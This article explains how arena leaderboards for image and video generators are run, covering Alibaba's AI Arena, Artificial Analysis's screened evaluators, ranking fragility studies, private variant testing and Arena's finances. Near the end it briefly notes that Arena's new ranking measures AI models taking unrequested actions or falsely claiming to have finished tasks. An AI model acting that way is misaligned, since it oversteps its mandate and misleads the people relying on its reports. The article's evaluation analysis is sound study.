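Alibaba makes image generators and runs an arena that ranks them. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) introduced AI Arena together with Qwen-Image, an openly released image model. Users see two anonymous images for the same prompt and either choose the better one or vote "both good" or "both bad". The arena uses these votes to compute Elo scores. Alibaba selected about 5,000 prompts and invited more than 200 evaluators from various professions, and the site is also open to the public. Each of the first six models took part in at least 10,000 battles, more than the average per model on Chatbot Arena in early 2024.

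Qwen-Image came third, 30 points behind Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, which means it should win about 46% of their decisive battles. Alibaba left out prompts that asked for Chinese text in the image, because most of the commercial rivals could not write it reliably. This excluded a task on which Qwen-Image had a clear advantage. *Z-Image* (2025) reports that on a separate test of long Chinese texts, Qwen-Image scored 0.946 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 0.619. Leaving out these prompts was fair to the competitors, but it makes the ranking less useful to someone designing a poster in Chinese.

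Later results do not suggest that Alibaba simply favors its own models. *Z-Image*, a report by another Alibaba team, reproduces a table of nine models from AI Arena. Google's two models led, Alibaba's Z-Image-Turbo was fourth with 1025 points, and Qwen-Image had dropped to sixth. Z-Image-Turbo's interval ran from 1010 to 1042 and overlapped with those of all three models above it, so under Chatbot Arena's rule it would share first place. The intervals are surprisingly wide, since the margin after 10,000 battles should be about 7 points, not 16. Either some models had fewer battles by then, or the Elo method added noise by giving recent votes more weight.

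The safeguards that Alibaba describes deal mainly with the voters. Anonymous images keep brand loyalty from affecting votes, many battles reduce sampling error, and the company promises to detect cheating and remove invalid votes. These safeguards don't limit the operator, who chooses the prompts, the competitors and the votes to discard. Alibaba's developers could also tune a model to the arena's prompts, which outsiders can see only one at a time. The Qwen team mentions no outside audit in its account of the arena, and no separation between the people who run the arena and those who train the models. The team also uses similar data in training, where annotators pick the best and worst of several images for a prompt.

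The choice of competitors has already produced a misleading ranking. *Z-Image* reports that Z-Image-Turbo came first among open-source models on AI Arena, which it calls "independent", but the table contains only one other open-source model, Alibaba's own Qwen-Image. Z-Image-Turbo's result on Artificial Analysis's image arena is better evidence, because the list was longer and Alibaba controlled neither the list nor the votes. Z-Image-Turbo ranked eighth there and was still the highest-ranked open-source model.

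The company also uses AI Arena in its marketing. In December 2025 Alibaba Cloud cited more than 10,000 blind rounds on the platform when it called the updated Qwen-Image-2512 the strongest open-source model. The model came fourth overall, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's new open Qwen image model aims for more natural-looking results*. For the next version, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) instead cites an outside ranking, Arena's text-to-image leaderboard of 22 April 2026, where the model was ninth in the world and first among Chinese models, with 1168 points.

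## Artificial Analysis's image and video arenas

Artificial Analysis is a company that measures the quality, speed and price of AI models. It opened an image arena in 2024 and now runs video arenas too. It has no model of its own in the contest, unlike Alibaba, which ranks its own image generators on AI Arena. Visitors' votes still decided its image ranking in June 2026, but the company now counts only votes from evaluators it has selected and checked.

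### Public votes on the company's prompts

In the 2024 design, the company picked two models at random, gave both the same prompt, and showed visitors the prompt and both images. Visitors chose the image that better matched the prompt, and the Elo system turned their choices into scores. According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the leaderboard started with only 14 models. They included commercial ones such as Midjourney and DALL·E, which GenAI-Arena left out. Midjourney v6 led with 1176 points, 20 more than Stable Diffusion 3, so it should have won about 53% of their battles.

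According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Model Leaderboard*, anyone who voted 30 times could also see a ranking based on their own choices. A personal ranking makes sense because tastes in pictures differ, but 30 votes on 14 models give each model only about four battles, too few to tell similar models apart. The feature probably did more to keep people voting than to help them choose a model.

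The biggest difference from Chatbot Arena was that voters did not write the prompts. Midjourney v6 took 85 seconds on average to make an image and had no API for other programs to use, but a company that chooses the prompts can prepare the images in advance, as GenAI-Arena did with its stored outputs. It can also cover many subjects evenly and exclude the sexual prompts that took up so much of GenAI-Arena's voting.

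The disadvantage of having people judge images from prompts they didn't write is that only the writer knows what they wanted. Someone who needs a birthday card for their father can tell which picture he would like, but a stranger can only check whether each picture matches the prompt and, if both do, choose the more attractive one. Developers can also prepare for prompts that stay in use for a long time. Whoever selects the prompts also influences the ranking. For example, a set with many poster prompts favors models that are good at lettering.

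### The switch to screened evaluators

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis still based its image ranking on "blind user votes", according to its *Text to Image Leaderboard*. By late November it counted only votes from "validated private evaluators", according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The public can still vote in the video arena, but the company's *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* states that those votes do not count toward any video ranking.

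The company's descriptions of the two methods give neither a date nor a reason for the switch. It may well have changed the voters when it moved the leaderboard to a new scale, between late June and late September, because the new scale is part of the current method. In June the model GPT Image 2 led with 1339 points on the old scale. By 29 September it had 1171 on the new one, where the open model FLUX.2 [dev] always has 1000 points.

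A worry about gaming would explain why Artificial Analysis stopped counting votes from strangers, but the closest it came to stating a reason was in a comment about a different product, its Decision Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data in the index from 25% to 45% that November, it said it wanted to "guard against benchmark gaming". The index scores models on fixed questions, and the company did not mention the arenas.

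GPT Image 2's score fell over the summer because a new reference point shifted every score, not because the model got worse. The gaps between models can still be compared, and some changed greatly.

| Model | June score | Points behind GPT Image 2 | September score | Points behind GPT Image 2 | September rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1339 | – | 1171 | – | 3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1265 | 74 | 1105 | 66 | 9 |
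| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1265 | 74 | 1020 | 151 | 28 |
| Nano Banana 2 (a preview version in June) | 1255 | 84 | 1124 | 47 | 6 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | 1230 | 109 | 993 | 178 | 48 |
| ERNIE Image | 1167 | 172 | 913 | 258 | 93 |

GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 had the same score in June. In September GPT Image 1.5 led by 85 points, which means it should win about 62% of their battles. The September margins of error were 8 or 9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

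The company also now counts only votes on a newer set of prompts, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new prompts from that of the new voters. A model would lose ground under the new method if its developers had tuned it to please casual visitors, or if it struggled with the diagrams and app designs that the company now asks for. Either way, a model's rank depended heavily on how the company ran the test.

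### A video battle, step by step

Artificial Analysis runs six video rankings, which cover generation from text, generation from a starting image, and editing, each with and without sound. The ranking for text prompts with sound uses 1,000 prompts. The company sorts them by ten uses, such as advertising, film and architecture, and by ten abilities, such as realistic physics, camera control and lip sync. That makes 100 combinations with about ten prompts each. For every battle, the software picks one combination, all equally likely, and then one of its prompts at random.

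Each model generates a ten-second clip if it can, at the same resolution and frame rate as the other models if it supports them. The company evens out the volume so that a louder clip has no advantage. Evaluators wear headphones and switch between the two clips in a single player. They get short hints about what to look for and cannot vote until each clip has played for at least eight seconds. A minimum viewing time matters more for video than for still images because a video can start well and get much worse near the end.

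Artificial Analysis describes quality checks only for text-to-video battles. About one battle in five is a check, a pair for which earlier viewers strongly agreed on the answer. Checks don't count toward the scores, but if an evaluator fails them, the company discards every vote from that session. Someone clicking at random would have an even chance of passing one check, and about a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten in a 50-battle session. The company has not published how long real sessions last or how many mistakes it tolerates.

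Checks of this kind catch careless voters more reliably than they catch voters with poor judgment. A voter who notices only obvious faults would pass every check, but the best models seldom make obvious mistakes, so the top of the ranking depends on comparisons between outputs of similar quality.

The company fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once and updates the scores every hour. It fixes the score of one model, Kling 3.0, at 1000, because otherwise every score could drift as models join or leave.

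The prompts are spread evenly across 100 kinds of work, so a tour of an unbuilt house counts as much as a clip for social media, however many people want each. Few customers would need that mix, so the rankings for each use or ability are often a better guide than the overall ranking.

The company also retires prompts that no longer separate the models. For images, it checks every month how often the higher-ranked model wins on each prompt and flags prompts where it wins only about half the time. Votes on the remaining prompts are more informative, but they make the models look further apart than they are on everyday requests. The company may also retire prompts that would have raised a lower-ranked model's score. If that model is unusually good at one kind of picture, its wins can cancel out the favorites' wins on those prompts and make the prompts look uninformative.

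Artificial Analysis changes its image prompts monthly, which makes it pointless to memorize individual prompts. But the list of uses and abilities they cover is public, and a developer can train a model on thousands of similar requests, so the company's claim that a rotating set "cannot be overfit" is too strong.

### Better votes and fragile rankings

The clearest benefit of screening is that outsiders can no longer manipulate the rankings with planted votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

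Huang and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on a few honest votes. Trying every combination of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the scores. Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. In both of those votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such odd votes may come from inattention, which quality checks are meant to catch.

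A later study seems to support expert voters more directly. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared seven sets of results, including MT-Bench, where experts judged the answers. To change the leader, they had to remove 92 of the 3,355 votes (2.7%) on MT-Bench, but only five (about 0.01%) on the Chatbot Arena data. Reversing votes instead of removing them took fewer changes, 46 on MT-Bench and three on Chatbot Arena.

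The experts may explain little of MT-Bench's robustness, however. MT-Bench covers only six models and uses 80 questions that researchers designed to tell models apart. When an AI judge replaced the experts, Huang and colleagues still had to remove 1.7% of the votes to change the leader, compared with 0.02% when an AI judge was used on Chatbot Arena's data. The results therefore differ far more between the two tests than between experts and an AI judge on the same test, so the prompts and the choice of models probably matter more than who votes.

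Huang and colleagues also found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top-ranked team, even though there was no doubt about who won those games. When the best competitors are close, a few results can decide first place, however good the judges are.

These tests also measure the worst case. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing votes at random barely changed the order. Reversing two models' order so that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order alone. Screening should therefore remove some noise, but a lead of a few points would still mean little.

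It also makes the votes harder to examine. Both studies used data that Chatbot Arena had released, and outsiders cannot repeat them on Artificial Analysis's evaluators unless the company publishes their votes. The company calls its evaluators "a large pool" but does not describe their countries, professions or pay. Chatbot Arena's voters are also anonymous, but anyone can become one. If the screened evaluators share a taste that most customers do not, collecting more votes from them will make the rankings more precise without correcting that bias.

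Artificial Analysis warns that its confidence intervals may be slightly too narrow because it calculates them as if votes by the same person or on the same prompt were independent.

### Private testing

Screening voters does not address what developers do before they publish a model, the main subject of a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in secret and publish only the best, as Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and the version that reached the top of the leaderboard was not the one Meta then released to the public.

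The study also found that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in far more battles than others, and that the site had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models. Some of its authors worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the site, and they said this experience had prompted the research.

Chatbot Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, so nobody can simply report the highest score from testing. Willison was disappointed, because a company can still try dozens of versions and release the one voters like best.

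Testing several variants can help a developer in two ways. First, the best score may be partly luck. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high by chance. Collecting new votes after the release removes that advantage. Second, the developer learns what voters like, such as bulleted lists or answers of a certain length. New votes cannot correct for this, because the later voters have the same tastes.

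Screened evaluators have tastes too, and a developer that can test enough variants will learn what they like. Artificial Analysis measures some models before their public release and reserves the right to decide how many variants of a model it lists. It says it takes no payment for listing a model or for favorable results. But it based its list of abilities partly on its "ongoing work with leading model labs", so the companies it ranks have some influence over what it tests.

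Willison suggested that Chatbot Arena state beside each top score how many variants the developer had tried and how those variants had performed. Artificial Analysis could do the same without revealing anything about its evaluators.

### Rankings as publicity

In April 2026 HappyHorse-1.0, a video model that no company had announced, climbed Artificial Analysis's video ranking. Entering a model anonymously carries little risk for its developer, because few people will connect a poor result with its maker. If the model does well, people start to ask who built it, and the developer gets publicity and a comparison with rivals before the launch. Readers of the ranking may never learn of other models that the same developer tried and withdrew.

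Named models get the same kind of publicity, and a company can keep advertising a rank long after the method that produced it has been dropped. In June the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二*, reported that HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was second in the world on the image ranking, behind only OpenAI, with 1265 points from more than 4,000 comparisons. The article presented anonymous public voting as a sign that the result reflected real users' preferences. By late September the model was 28th. Of the 27 models above it, 14 had come out since the start of June. The other 13 were older, but in June only GPT Image 2 had scored higher than HiDream's model. New rivals and the change in scores therefore each explain roughly half of the fall.

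### Who pays for the votes

Chatbot Arena's successor has become a valuable company because developers care about their rank. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed results based on its users' feedback. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that customers can also see samples of the underlying data. These samples let customers check the results, but they also show paying developers more about what voters like.

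The service's annualized revenue was $30 million by January 2026 and $100 million by June. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, notes that customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if they test less. In October investors invested another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

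Arena announced the investment together with a new ranking of how well models behave, which covers faults such as taking unrequested actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that the company said in the announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI, and presented itself as one. Part of Arena's income, however, comes from the developers whose models it ranks. This is a good reason to publish the votes and the rules for private testing, though it does not prove that Arena favors its customers.

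A large audience is not enough to support such a business. Yupp, another site that asked people to compare AI models' answers, closed in March 2026 despite having 1.3 million users.
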